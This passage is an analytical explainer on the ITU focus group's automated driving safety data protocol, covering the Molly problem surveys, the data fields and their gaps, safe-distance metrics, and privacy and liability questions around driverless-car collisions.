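# The ITU focus group's reports on an automated driving safety data protocol

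## What are these reports, and what question did they set out to answer?

The Focus Group on AI for autonomous and assisted driving (FG-AI4AD) was a working group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for information and communication technology. Between January 2020 and September 2022, it drafted the automated driving safety data protocol, a proposed standard for how driving software outputs the data an outsider would need to judge how safely it drives. The work covered automated driving systems, meaning hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, and assistance systems that warn, brake or steer to support a human driver. The group wanted measurement to continue on public roads after approval, which it called continual monitoring. It published three technical reports in the protocol's series.

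ITU's permanent study groups write its standards, which are called Recommendations and are voluntary unless a law requires them. ITU describes a focus group as an "arms-length" entity that chooses its own members, methods and type of output, and whose products do not have the status of Recommendations. FG-AI4AD was open to anyone interested and reported to Study Group 16, which deals with multimedia. By October 2021 it had nearly 350 participants from the car industry, telecoms, universities and regulators, according to Swissinfo's *On the road to regulating self-driving cars*.

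### A driving permit for software

The idea came out of motorsport. Bryn Balcombe, who chaired the group, was chief strategy officer of Roborace, a company that staged races for self-driving cars. In racing, technical regulations govern the car and sporting regulations govern how the driver behaves. Balcombe wanted the same division on the road, with one set of rules for the vehicle, its sensors and its computers, and another for the "AI driver". The Autonomous Drivers Alliance (ADA), a non-profit that Roborace had set up, took this proposal to an ITU summit in Geneva in May 2019, as AI for Good's *A driving license for autonomous vehicles* reported. The ADA asked for a "Turing Test for the road", a minimum standard of driving that countries would share. Developers would have to prove that their AI never drives carelessly, dangerously or recklessly, that it always remains "aware, willing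 and able" to avoid collisions, and that it drives at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

ITU's *TSB Circular 209* (2019) records that Study Group 16 approved the group's terms of reference on 17 October 2019. When ITU announced the group, it said that the test could become the basis of an International Driving Permit for AI, and that the right to hold the permit would depend on continuous assessment of the AI's behaviour on the road.

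In slides that ITU published from the opening workshop in January 2020, Balcombe explained "aware, willing and able" as what everyone on the road assumes of other drivers. The law regulates drunk, drowsy and distracted driving because it breaks that assumption. A breathalyser can't show whether software is fit to drive, so other evidence is needed. The group looked for it in the software's own data about what it perceived and did.

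The group's home page, ITU's *Focus Group on AI for autonomous and assisted driving (FG-AI4AD)*, also lists international agreement on a minimal performance threshold among the group's aims. But the published specification defines the data and leaves the safety metrics and their thresholds to future standards and regulations.

### The three reports

The group concluded on 29 September 2022 and handed three documents to Study Group 16. The main technical document is FGAI4AD-01, ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), subtitled "Specification". Balcombe edited it, and the group approved it at its closing meeting. It aims to define the minimum data needed to analyse, after the event, how a vehicle interacted with other road users.

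The older report, FGAI4AD-02, is ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), subtitled "Ethical and legal considerations of continual monitoring". It deals with public expectations, the opinions of ethics expert groups, and liability in the United States and the European Union. Nynke Vellinga of the University of Groningen edited it, and the group approved it on 2 December 2021.

The last report, FGAI4AD-03, is ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), subtitled "Practical demonstrators". Jorrit Kuipers of the Dutch company Green Dino edited it, and the group approved it on the same day as the specification. It describes test sites in the Netherlands, Singapore and London. The group first intended these sites to implement the protocol but, "for practical reasons", decided only to describe them.

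All three reports are informative, so they place no requirements on manufacturers. Each opens with a note that mandatory provisions are outside its scope and that ITU Recommendations should cite it only in a bibliography.

The group's second report, TR02, appears to have been renamed. *Initial agreed work programme (deliverables) of FG-AI4AD* (2020), dated September, lists it as "Public safety benefits of continual monitoring", with Vellinga as editor. There is no sign of a separate report under that title. FGAI4AD-02 has the same number and editor, and its clause 8.1 still refers to TR02 by the old title.

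The contents changed along with the title. The 2020 and 2021 scopes both include liability and the public's "justified expectations" of these systems, meaning the safety that people are entitled to expect of a product. But the 2020 scope began with the public safety benefits of the protocol and "the benefits of risk-based evaluation", and the 2021 scope contains neither phrase. The one report that the group had planned as a case for the safety benefit of monitoring thus became a report on what the public may expect and the legal consequences when a vehicle falls short. The scope of FGAI4AD-03 restores some of the dropped material by including the benefits of standardized field monitoring, though in connection with a description of test sites.

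### The Molly problem

To shape the requirements for data and metrics, the group used the "Molly problem", which ITU (2020) introduced at a workshop on 16 September 2020. In this hypothetical case, a self-driving vehicle with nobody inside hits a young girl called Molly, who is crossing the road alone. There are no eye-witnesses. The question is what should happen next.

ADA and the Technical University of Munich devised the Molly problem as a counterpoint to the trolley problem, the philosopher Philippa Foot's 1967 dilemma about whom a runaway vehicle should kill when it cannot spare everyone. Self-driving cars had renewed interest in that dilemma, above all through the Moral Machine experiment of 2018, which collected millions of answers about whom an automated car should sacrifice. In the ethical and legal report, ITU argues that the intuitive appeal of such puzzles may have distracted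 from the technical difficulties of automated driving and from broader ethical questions. In a trolley problem, the moral choice comes before the crash and the car is assumed to know exactly what is in front of it, whereas the Molly problem starts after a crash that the car may not have noticed.

The vehicle is empty, so there is no driver to question, and Molly has no companion who could speak for her. Apart from physical traces and whatever Molly can say, the only source of information is the vehicle's data. The rest of the story is deliberately vague so that respondents consider the many ways such a collision could happen. ITU considers the scenario highly likely as automated vehicles spread, and points to the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle struck in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver in that car did not see Herzberg until the collision was unavoidable. ITU suggests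 that the driver might well have missed a lighter impact altogether.

For human drivers the law already has an answer to "what next?". Article 31 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic obliges a driver to stop, to keep the site safe, to preserve traces that could help determine responsibility and, if someone is hurt, to notify the police. Balcombe (2022), in *AGI Road Safety*, asked what the useful traces would be when software is driving, and arrived at four things an investigator would want to know:

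- whether the AI understood the situation
- whether it understood the hazards
- whether it carried out the right mitigating action
- whether the outcome complied with the convention's duty not to endanger others

Balcombe pointed out in AI for Good's *Self-driving cars* that the existing "black boxes" for automated vehicles only indicate whether a human or the system was in control, or whether there was a request to hand over control.

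The UN's vehicle regulators were guarded when ITU presented the Molly problem to their working party on automated vehicles in September 2020 and suggested that recorders should collect further data (ITU, 2020). The vice-chair replied that the definition of AI needed clarifying and invited ITU to join one of the existing expert groups. Canada's representative stressed the need to avoid redundancy and overlap.

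### The public consultation of October 2020

Matthias Uhl and Sebastian Krügel, then at the Technical University of Munich, turned the story into a survey together with ADA. ITU printed the responses from 11 to 20 October 2020 in the demonstrator report:

| Would you expect… | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| the software to be aware of the collision | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| to stop at the site | 94% | 4% | 2% |
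| to indicate a hazard to other road users | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| to alert emergency services | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| to recall the time of the collision | 99% | n/a | 1% |
| to recall its location | 99% | n/a | 1% |
| to recall when it identified the collision risk | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| to recall if it detected Molly | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| to recall when it detected Molly | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| to recall if it detected Molly as a human | 91% | 6% | 3% |
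| to recall when it detected Molly as a human | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| to recall whether it took mitigating action | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| to recall when it took that action | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| to recall what action it took | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| similar recall for near misses | 88% | 5% | 7% |
| a ban on driving for software without recall | 72% | 15% | 12% |

Balcombe's slides include one more item, the speed at collision, which 98% expected the software to recall. The slides also report 73% support for the ban. The printed row adds up to 99, so the difference is probably due to rounding or an error.

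ITU gives no sample size with the table and does not explain how it found the respondents. According to AI for Good, the organisers circulated the survey before a panel discussion at that year's summit and had 300 responses by the time of the event. The percentages AI for Good quotes for near misses and for the ban are within a point of the consultation's, so all or most of the respondents are very likely the same people. ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance* invited any visitor to take the survey online. Krügel described the supporters of a ban as "very excited about the future of autonomous vehicles". Because the respondents selected themselves, and the organisers reached at least some of them through an event about the good that AI can do, the figures cannot be taken to represent the public of any country.

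The wording also makes agreement easy. Every question is framed in the same direction, and almost none mentions a downside to answering "yes". "Expect" is also ambiguous, since expecting a car to stop can mean predicting that it will or demanding that it does. The scores of 97% and 99% mostly show that hardly anyone in this group would accept an empty car hitting a child and driving on. The bottom two rows are more informative. Support was still high for a near miss, where there is no victim and no impact for a recorder to react to. It dropped to 72% on the one question where respondents had to give something up, which was the use of vehicles that lack the capability.

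### An experiment on hit-and-run by software

Between November 2020 and January 2021, Krügel, Uhl and Balcombe put related questions to a commercial online panel of 1,138 US residents. ITU's ethical and legal report summarises this study and omits the consultation figures, which is sensible because the study is much stronger evidence.

Its central part is a variant of the trolley problem. An automated vehicle without passengers approaches a point where the road narrows. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.2% risk that it kills five road workers. If it changes lanes, there is a 1% risk that it kills one. The expected number of deaths is the same either way (0.002 × 5 = 0.01 × 1 = 0.01), and participants in an earlier study had split evenly between the two options. The researchers then varied which collisions the car could detect. One group read nothing about this. A second group read that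 the car would detect a collision with the five workers, and would then stop, call the police and record the accident, but would not detect a collision with the single worker. A third group read the reverse. Any collision was fatal whether or not the car detected it, so nothing the car did afterwards could help the victims.

Detection had no effect on who lived, but it still changed people's answers substantially. With no information about detection, 61% wanted the car to change lanes and put the single worker at risk. That share fell to 48% when the car would have driven on from the single worker without noticing, and rose to 72% when it would have driven on from the five without noticing, a difference of 24 points between the two cases.

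One weakness of the result is that the team analysed only the 612 participants who correctly answered a deliberately hard comprehension question, dropping nearly half the sample. The researchers regard this as a sign of data quality, but it also means the finding describes careful readers. Because the question came after the scenario, the exclusions could also have unbalanced the randomly assigned groups. On the characteristics the team measured, the groups differed only in age, and the effect remained in regressions with control variables.

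Balcombe's later slides present the shift under the heading of deontological ethics, the view that acts are right or wrong by duty and not by outcome. The data do not fully support this interpretation because, as the researchers conceded, participants may have thought that a recorded accident would help engineers prevent the next one, which is a reason based on outcomes.

The same participants were also asked directly what automated vehicles should do and what they would do, two senses of "expect" that the consultation did not separate. Between 91% and 94% said that the vehicles should call the police, stop and record the accident, and between 81% and 91% believed that they would. This latter belief was largely mistaken, since automated vehicles did not fully have these capabilities and no regulation clearly required them. The agreement is harder to dismiss as the view of enthusiasts than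 the consultation's, because the participants were more fearful of automated vehicles than excited about them, with average ratings of 3.9 for fear and 2.7 for excitement on scales from 0 to 6.

Respondents also used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate their preference for a car with the capability at equal price and quality, where 100 meant a clear preference, and their willingness to pay for the equipment. Average ratings were between 82 and 91 for preference and between 65 and 71 for willingness to pay. The researchers at first took the lower ratings to mean that people were not reluctant to bear the cost. ITU's report puts more weight on the gap, as a possible sign that the market alone would not deliver what people want and that regulation might be needed. That inference is shaky if it rests on the gap alone, because the ratings are slider positions rather than sums of money, and nearly everyone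 likes a feature better when it is free. ITU makes a better argument in the same chapter, which is that manufacturers left to decide what to install may neglect pedestrians and cyclists altogether. Like Molly, they are not the ones buying the car.

ITU also concludes, more strangely, that if people really care this much about detection, a car's software should penalise manoeuvres after which it might fail to notice a collision. Changing lanes is an example, because it makes side impacts more likely and the sensors on a car's sides tend to be weaker. Taken literally, this would have a car accept some extra danger to people so that it could be sure of recording the harm. It is more natural to read the participants as wanting better collision sensors, which would remove the conflict.

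These answers are good evidence of what people regard as a driver's basic duties, and of how wrong they can be about what a product does. Both matter for product liability, because whether a vehicle is defective depends partly on the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The answers are weak evidence of what people would give up in exchange. Krügel, Uhl and Balcombe raised the possibility that the necessary technology might delay the introduction of automated vehicles, but their results don't show how long a delay people would accept. Neither survey asked respondents to weigh a car's ability to recall events against the privacy of everyone its sensors pick up. Only data from the road can show whether a car that remembers its near misses goes on to have fewer collisions.

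## What data would a vehicle have to output, and how does the protocol work?

Driving software makes decisions using a world model, an internal picture of where the vehicle is and of the road users and objects around it. Under the protocol, the software would also convert this model into a standard format and publish it as a stream of data while driving. A separate program, the monitor, would use the stream to assess how safely the vehicle behaves. Manufacturers could keep their own internal formats because the protocol standardises only the output.

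The monitor would use the positions and speeds in the stream to calculate safety metrics, such as the distance to a pedestrian, and flag an event whenever a metric crossed its threshold. FGAI4AD-01 sets no thresholds, so two countries could use identical data and disagree about which events count as near misses.

ITU's *Automotive Artificial Intelligence Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (2023), a set of slides by Balcombe, lists five places where the monitor could run. It could run on the same operating system as the driving software, on the same computer but a separate operating system, on its own computer in the vehicle, at the edge of the wireless network, or in a cloud data centre. Balcombe wanted to leave regulators free to choose. A fault in a shared computer could disable both the driving software and the monitor, while a monitor in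 the cloud would survive the destruction of the car but depend on network coverage.

### The minimum data

ITU considers the following to be the minimum for a wide range of safety metrics:

- the time, in milliseconds since the start of 2004
- the vehicle's latitude, longitude and altitude
- the vehicle's identity and type
- the motion of the "ego vehicle", the one whose driving the monitor assesses, including its speed, heading, acceleration and rate of turn, along with its length and width
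- the other road users and objects that the ego vehicle perceives

The clock does not count leap seconds, so it runs five seconds ahead of ordinary time. An investigator who forgot this when comparing the data with security-camera footage would misplace a car travelling at 30 km/h by about 42 metres. The standard entry for identity includes the parts of the vehicle identification number that describe the manufacturer and model, but not the part that distinguishes cars of the same model. ITU notes that this last part would have to be added as an extension.

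The entry for a perceived object has 35 components, of which only three are compulsory: the time of measurement and the object's x and y coordinates, each with a confidence value. The object's speed, size, height above the ground and classification are optional, as is the identifier that would link the object from one update to the next. ITU explains that the detail of world models varies between systems. But a manufacturer could satisfy the format by reporting only the three compulsory components. A monitor could estimate a lone pedestrian's speed from successive positions, but in a crowd it could easily confuse one person with another.

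Where manufacturers do fill in the classification, it distinguishes ordinary pedestrians from road workers and first responders, and bicycles from wheelchairs and e-scooters. It has no category for children. Classification matters for judging a manoeuvre as well as explaining a collision. In its ethical and legal report, ITU gives the example of a vehicle that is passing between a parked car and a pedestrian and should leave more room on the pedestrian's side. A monitor can't check that the vehicle did so without knowing which object is the person.

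The rest of the specification covers optional context, such as the type of road and lane, the intensity of rain, the vehicle's lights, and whether a pedestrian is on a zebra crossing or a pavement. It also includes codes for traffic events, such as red-light violations and volcanic eruptions. One code is for children on the road, but it records their presence as an event rather than as a property of a particular object.

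### A dictionary borrowed from vehicle communications

ITU took these fields from a dictionary that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) maintains for the messages that vehicles broadcast to each other and to roadside equipment. It based the ego vehicle's data on awareness messages, in which a vehicle reports its own position and motion. The data about other road users is based on collective perception messages, in which a vehicle shares what its sensors have detected so that others can learn about a pedestrian they cannot see.

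The reuse means manufacturers don't have to support another format, and it makes data from cars and roadside sensors easier to combine. It probably also explains why so many fields are optional. Broadcast messages have to be short, and a driver behind a parked lorry benefits from a warning that something is moving on the other side even if nobody knows what it is, though an investigator would need to know more.

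ETSI has since updated or replaced all the documents that supplied the fields. ITU cites the 2014 edition of the dictionary. ETSI began the dictionary's second release with *Applications and facilities layer common data dictionary* (2022), two months after the focus group closed, and revised it again in 2024. ETSI's *Cooperative Awareness Service* (2026) succeeds the 2013 standard for awareness messages. For collective perception, ITU had to rely on a preparatory study, ETSI's *Analysis of the Collective Perception Service (CPS)* (2019), because the full specification, *Collective Perception Service* (2023), did not yet exist. ETSI has also revised its specification for messages about vulnerable road users.

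Some of the citations were wrong from the start. FGAI4AD-01 includes an indicator of safe distance that, according to ETSI's revision notes, first appeared in the second release of the dictionary. It isn't in the 2014 edition, so ITU presumably worked from a draft of the new release. This should be easy to fix, because ETSI designed its newer awareness messages so that older receivers can still decode them and use the parts they recognise. But companies exchanging data need to know which edition to implement, and the 2022 text doesn't make that clear.

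### Publishing, subscribing and asking

To move the data, ITU chose Zenoh, open-source software that carries messages between programs over anything from a cable inside a car to a 5G network. Each item of data has a name that resembles a file path. In ITU's scheme, the recent path of a car with the made-up identifier car42 could have this name:

`itu/its/cdd/2.1.1/vehicle/car42/path-history`

In the name, "cdd" stands for the common data dictionary. The dictionary's version number follows, so a receiver can tell which edition applies, and then the category, the vehicle and the item. The car publishes each new value under this name, and every monitor subscribed to the name receives it. A monitor can also send a query to fetch stored data or to start a calculation on the computer that holds the data, so that only the result has to be sent.

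An asterisk in place of the vehicle's identifier matches every vehicle. One of ITU's sample queries uses this to request the path history of all vehicles at a particular location. An investigator who knew only where Molly was found could use such a query to look for the cars that had passed her. The same query could reveal the movements of people who had nothing to do with the collision, and the specification has no rules about who may send it. The specification also has no example of how to name a perceived object, although an investigator would most want data about such objects.

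ITU argues that publishing the world model in place of raw sensor data keeps bandwidth and storage small. It gives no figures and sets no update rate, but a rough estimate supports the claim. Suppose that a vehicle reports 50 objects ten times a second and that each takes up 100 bytes:

50 × 10 × 100 = 50,000 bytes per second, or 180 megabytes per hour

Text formats such as JSON, which ITU also allows, might need ten times as much. One uncompressed high-definition camera produces about 187 megabytes every second (1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 3 bytes × 30 frames). Compression narrows the gap considerably, but a car has several cameras. Even in the compact format, a thousand vehicles that each drove ten hours a day would generate 1.8 terabytes of object lists daily. Chapman (2022) raised storage as one of several unresolved issues in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a study of monitoring for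 the UK's Department for Transport. ITU's protocol allows a vehicle to record all the time or only when an event triggers it. Recording on a trigger saves space, but it preserves only what the monitor recognises as an event.

### When is a distance unsafe?

The safe-distance indicator is the nearest thing to a metric in the specification. It is optional, and ITU copied the rule from ETSI. The indicator compares the lateral, longitudinal and vertical distances between two road users with a minimum for each, and turns to "false", meaning unsafe, only if all three distances are too short at once and the confidence is at least 90%:

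unsafe if P(lateral < minimum *and* longitudinal < minimum *and* vertical < minimum) ≥ 0.9

Requiring all three makes sense because a car may pass close beside a parked vehicle's bumper without being about to hit it from behind, and it may drive directly under a pedestrian on a footbridge. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the 90% applies to the three conditions together, as in the formula above, or to each one separately. If it applies separately and the measurement errors are independent, the combined confidence could be as low as 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

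In an example with invented numbers, a car travelling at 30 km/h has minimum safe distances of 1.5 metres to the side, 12 metres ahead and 3 metres vertically. Its sensors place a child on the road 9 metres ahead and 1.2 metres to the side of the car's path. The forward and vertical distances are clearly below their minimums, so only the lateral distance is in doubt. If the lateral measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the probability that the child is closer than 1.5 metres is 93%, and the indicator reports an unsafe distance. With a less precise sensor whose standard deviation is 0.3 metres, the probability drops to 84% and the same situation counts as safe. The rule treats a situation as safe when the measurement is too uncertain, which avoids false alarms but makes a car with poor sensors look better.

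Distance alone is also a crude measure of danger. The car in the example would reach the child in 1.1 seconds. A car doing 50 km/h would cover 15 metres in the same time, but it would pass the test because the minimum is 12 metres. Sensible minimums would therefore have to rise with speed. Chapman lists 17 measures of dangerous proximity, many of which account for speed or braking, and notes that their thresholds vary with the vehicle, the country and the road. Even ITU's simple rule requires more than the compulsory data, because it uses vertical distance, which depends on a coordinate that manufacturers may leave out.

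ITU is not entirely consistent about what should happen once the monitor finds a distance unsafe. It describes the protocol as a tool for examining behaviour after the event, which does not interfere with the driving software's decisions and is not meant to prevent near misses. But a few paragraphs later, it allows the monitor to publish alerts in real time and the driving software to use them. For example, the software might respond to a near miss with a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping.

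The two descriptions are compatible up to a point, because an alert about a near miss comes too late to prevent that near miss. But a monitor whose alerts can stop a car is part of the system that drives it. A false alert could leave the vehicle stationary in traffic, and a delayed one could trigger a manoeuvre that no longer fits the situation. A regulator would want evidence that the monitor was safe, which matters much less for a program that only keeps records. The manufacturer would also have a reason to tune the software to avoid alerts, which is useful only if the alerts are a good measure of danger.

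### The Molly collision, field by field

Balcombe's slides group the questions from the October 2020 consultation under situational awareness, hazard awareness and mitigating action, but do not match them to data fields. The table below does, and its verdicts come from an independent reading of the field list in FGAI4AD-01, not from ITU.

| What respondents expected the software to recall | Relevant data | Would the data answer it? |
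|---|---|---|
| time, place and speed of the collision | time, vehicle position, vehicle speed | yes, if someone can identify the moment of impact |
| whether it detected Molly | an object at her position | yes, if the recording covers the approach |
| when it detected her | the object's first appearance; its identifier and age (both optional) | usually, if the recording starts early enough |
| whether and when it detected her as a human | classification (optional) | only if the manufacturer supplies it |
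| when it identified the collision risk | a collision-risk code (optional) | not from the minimum data |
| whether, when and how it took mitigating action | speed, acceleration, rate of turn | mostly, but not the reason for the action |
| similar details for near misses | all of the above | only if the monitor or recorder captures them |

The condition in the first row is hard to meet because none of the fields records an impact, and the accident codes mention lorries, buses and hazardous materials but not pedestrians. An impact may also be hard to detect from the car's speed. If a car weighing 1,800 kg hits a 25 kg child at 30 km/h and carries her along, it slows by only about 0.4 km/h, which is hard to tell from light braking. The alternative is to look for the moment when the outlines of the car and Molly overlap, which requires her size as well as her position. The remaining questions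 are easier to answer if other evidence establishes the time of impact.

The age field is of limited help in working out when the software detected Molly, because it stops counting at 1.5 seconds. A car at 30 km/h travels 12.5 metres in that time. To find out whether the software had been tracking her for two seconds or ten, an investigator would need a longer recording and a stable identifier.

The gap on classification is the most serious for meeting the public's expectations. A system could follow the format correctly and output her position without indicating that she was a person. Nobody could then tell from the data whether the software had failed to recognise her or had not reported its classification.

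The optional data would give some information about what happened after an accident. The vehicle's speed would show whether it stopped, and its turn signals would show whether it warned other traffic. One code indicates whether an automatic emergency call went out.

None of the listed fields records whether an automated system was driving. The optional field for acceleration control covers the pedals, emergency braking, collision warning, two forms of cruise control and the speed limiter, but has no value for an automated driving system. Molly's vehicle was empty, but someone might have been operating it remotely. In its ethical and legal report, ITU asks whether the vehicle should have stopped and handed control to a remote operator. The protocol's data would not show whether it did so. The omission would be worse with an occupied car, though the existing "black boxes" do log whether an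 automated system was driving.

The fields do not include predictions or plans either. They record Molly's position and motion but not where the software predicted she would go, and the car's actual path but not the one it had planned. If the car braked late, the software may have predicted that Molly would wait at the kerb, or it may have predicted the danger and miscalculated the braking. The recorded motion could look the same in both cases, so the fields cannot fully answer Balcombe's question about whether the AI understood the hazards.

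ETSI has since added optional sections to the awareness message that would help with the plans. They cover a vehicle's possible future paths and the systems that control its movement. The 2026 version gives assisted and automated parking as examples of these systems. A revised protocol could adopt both, but a vehicle's forecast of its own path would still not show what it expected Molly to do.

### What the vehicle did not see

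This assumes that Molly was in the world model. If the sensors or the software missed her, the stream contains no object at her position, so the monitor cannot calculate a distance or flag an event. A recorder triggered by such an event would save nothing, and the drive would look uneventful.

This is the design's main weakness, and it affects comparisons between vehicles as well as individual cases. Suppose two fleets each have 100 dangerous encounters with pedestrians, and one fleet's software perceives 95 of the pedestrians while the other's perceives 60. If the monitors flag every encounter with a perceived pedestrian, the fleet with worse perception will appear to have far fewer near misses. The specification also has no test of whether the published data matches the internal world model, so conversion errors could hide more objects.

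The problem is less severe after a reported collision. Molly's injuries show that she was there, and a continuous recording without her in it would be strong evidence that the software had missed her or failed to report her. A monitor can also spot some late detections by itself. If a pedestrian first appears in the data three metres in front of the car, in the middle of an open road, the software probably overlooked her until then. Chapman recommends watching for uncertain perception and classification, which the protocol could support if manufacturers supplied the optional confidence values. None of this helps with a near miss in which the vehicle never perceives the pedestrian and nobody complains.

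Those cases can be checked by comparing the vehicle's data with data from another source. ITU aligned the protocol with ETSI's messages partly to allow safety evaluation across several vehicles and roadside infrastructure. For example, a camera at a crossing might report a pedestrian at a time and place where an approaching car's list contains nothing. The shared dictionary would make the mismatch easy to find.

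The data would not always be easy to interpret. Small errors in position or timing can make one pedestrian look like two, and when two sources disagree, either could be wrong. Fog may hide the same person from both. A pedestrian may also be present even if a neighbouring car doesn't report one, because vehicles don't necessarily broadcast everything they perceive. *Analysis of Message Generation Rules for Collective Perception* says the rules for when vehicles send these messages are important to both the service's performance and the network load. ETSI's awareness messages are digitally signed so that a receiver can check that the sender has permission to send them, but a correctly signed message can still contain a wrong position.

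The early evidence for collective perception was also somewhat optimistic. According to *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Collective Perception*, the simulations in ETSI's 2019 analysis left out processing time and treated every object in a sensor's direct line of sight as detected. Because detection was perfect, the simulations can't show how often a second observer would catch what the first one missed.

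The most important requirement is a second observer. Molly was alone, and a quiet street may have no other equipped vehicle or roadside sensor. Chapman suggests using reports from passengers and other road users, security cameras and the media, but warns that they can be subjective, biased and hard to standardise. TRL, the British transport research company that published Chapman's study, proposes a monitoring scheme that also relies mainly on data from inside the vehicle.

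## Who should get the data after a collision, and what could it prove?

If a self-driving car hit Molly on an empty street, most of the evidence would be in the car or on the servers of the company behind it, and her family would probably sue that company. ITU's ethical and legal report discusses who else should have the data. It goes through 20 recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2020, and considers what each would mean for Molly. ITU concludes that the recommendations cover important ethical aspects of her case. Nick Reed helped write the recommendations and also contributed to ITU's report, so this conclusion is not independent.

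### Explaining one collision and preventing the next

ITU's recommendations include a duty to explain, which means that a developer should be able to show investigators whether and when the car detected Molly, whether and when it classified her as a pedestrian, what it predicted she would do, and which other hazards it was tracking. This information might also help the developer show that no better outcome was possible, if the car perceived every relevant hazard, predicted well and acted in time. The protocol's data leaves out predictions, so the developer would also have to share its internal logs to support that defence.

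The ITU considers it unethical to hold an individual programmer responsible for a collision unless they acted maliciously, even if investigators could trace it to their code. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Two of these airliners crashed, killing 346 people. A congressional committee found production pressure, faulty design assumptions and a "culture of concealment", among other failings, but Boeing's statement about its $2.5 billion settlement focused on two former employees.

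In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise had video of the whole sequence. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage Cruise showed it the next day ended at the first stop, but Cruise disputed this. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. If regulators had had direct access to the complete data, they would have depended less on Cruise's account.

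Other developers could learn from Molly's collision without knowing whose car hit her. ITU points to aviation, where manufacturers and airlines share incident data after removing the details that identify anyone. It expects some developers to resist sharing their data because it is commercially sensitive.

Hiding the company's identity is also difficult. Driverless cars rarely hit children and the press would report most cases, so a competitor could recognise this one from the date and the street. Making the location vague enough to prevent that would remove the road layout, which other developers would want to study. Near misses suit the aviation model better because they are more common and the public seldom hears of them. But even in aviation, an industry known for sharing incident data, the manufacturer of the 737 MAX withheld information from its regulator. Anonymous sharing can supplement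 an investigator's access to the full record but can't replace it.

### The privacy of a child who cannot consent

Molly never agreed to let the car record her. ITU notes that consent would have to come from her legal guardians, but it thinks that investigating the collision would probably be a lawful reason to process the data without consent. In a 2023 report on data privacy, Chapman is more definite that consent cannot work for pedestrians and other motorists, because they, unlike passengers, have no chance to accept terms before the journey. Chapman considers "legitimate interest" the more likely legal basis. It requires the operator to have a purpose that the wider public shares, such as safety, and to collect only what is necessary and proportionate.

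Chapman recommends blurring faces and number plates during recording where possible, and putting signs on vehicles to tell people that they may be on camera. The protocol's lists of objects reveal less than video, but they still pose a privacy problem. Chapman treats a person's position as personal data, and Molly's path across the road becomes information about her once someone connects it with her name.

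Molly has a strong interest in keeping the data, because it may be her best evidence. People who appear in the recording but had nothing to do with the collision have more reason to object. An investigator could reasonably receive the minutes around the impact without a day's worth of other people's movements. Continual monitoring is harder to limit to a few minutes, and Chapman suggests keeping data from vehicles in use for seven years.

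ITU endorses the principle that a child should be at no greater risk from an automated vehicle than an adult, although a child is smaller and harder for sensors to detect. Checking whether a fleet meets that standard requires knowing which pedestrians were children. Chapman accepts that labels such as "child" help safety analysis but wants separate controls on them, because they reveal legally protected characteristics. The protocol has no category for children, which avoids this problem but makes it impossible to compare the risks to children and adults from its data alone.

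### Is the software a driver in law?

Whether a car behaved wrongly depends partly on which traffic rules applied to it. The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* register lists 91 parties to the 1968 convention, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Lawyers disagreed about what this meant for automation. Bryant Walker Smith's *New technologies and old treaties* (2020) describes one interpretation, that only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver, so at least some automated vehicles would not have one.

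A new article, 34bis, was meant to settle the matter. *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2020), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), states that the requirement is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with technical regulations and with domestic legislation on its operation. The amendment was still pending when ITU completed its report. It entered into force on 14 July 2022, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*.

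ITU argues that the system satisfies the requirement without being a driver, because the convention defines a driver as a person. The convention's rules for drivers, such as those on overtaking, would then not apply to the system, and each country would have to write its own rules. ITU predicts that these differing rules would hinder cross-border traffic. It also fears that manufacturers could press countries with little bargaining power into passing laws that favour them.

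When ITU presented the report to the UN's vehicle regulators in May 2022, the carmakers' international association, OICA, said its members interpreted the article differently. ITU's representative then clarified that the report's interpretation was that of the focus group's participants, not an ITU position. The governments that proposed the amendment had described it as a consistent approach that respected the convention's substantive requirements. In a comparative-law opinion, the Swiss legal institute ISDC (2022) also expected countries to develop their own legislation, but described this as a more liberal replacement for a restrictive regime.

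ITU's reading fits the wording, since the article removes the need for a driver without transferring the driver's duties to the system. The practical effect may be milder than ITU fears, because a country can apply its existing traffic rules to automated vehicles through the domestic legislation that the article mentions. Those rules were never fully uniform across countries. Finland, for example, reserved the right to let cyclists overtake other vehicles on the right.

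The reading also creates a problem for the focus group, whose surveys started from the convention's duty to stop after an accident and preserve traces. If the software is not a driver, an equivalent duty for an empty car would presumably have to come from national law or technical regulations. UN regulators later adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

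### Molly v. Manufacturer

The United States is not a party to the 1968 convention, and its product liability law varies from state to state. ITU describes a typical lawsuit, in which Molly's parents or another representative could sue the manufacturer for strict liability, negligence or both.

In a strict liability claim, Molly's side has to show that, more likely than not, the car was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it left the manufacturer, it reached its user without substantial change, and the defect caused her injuries, however careful the manufacturer was. The manufacturer's conduct does matter in a negligence claim, where Molly's side has to prove that the manufacturer owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would expect, and caused the harm as a result.

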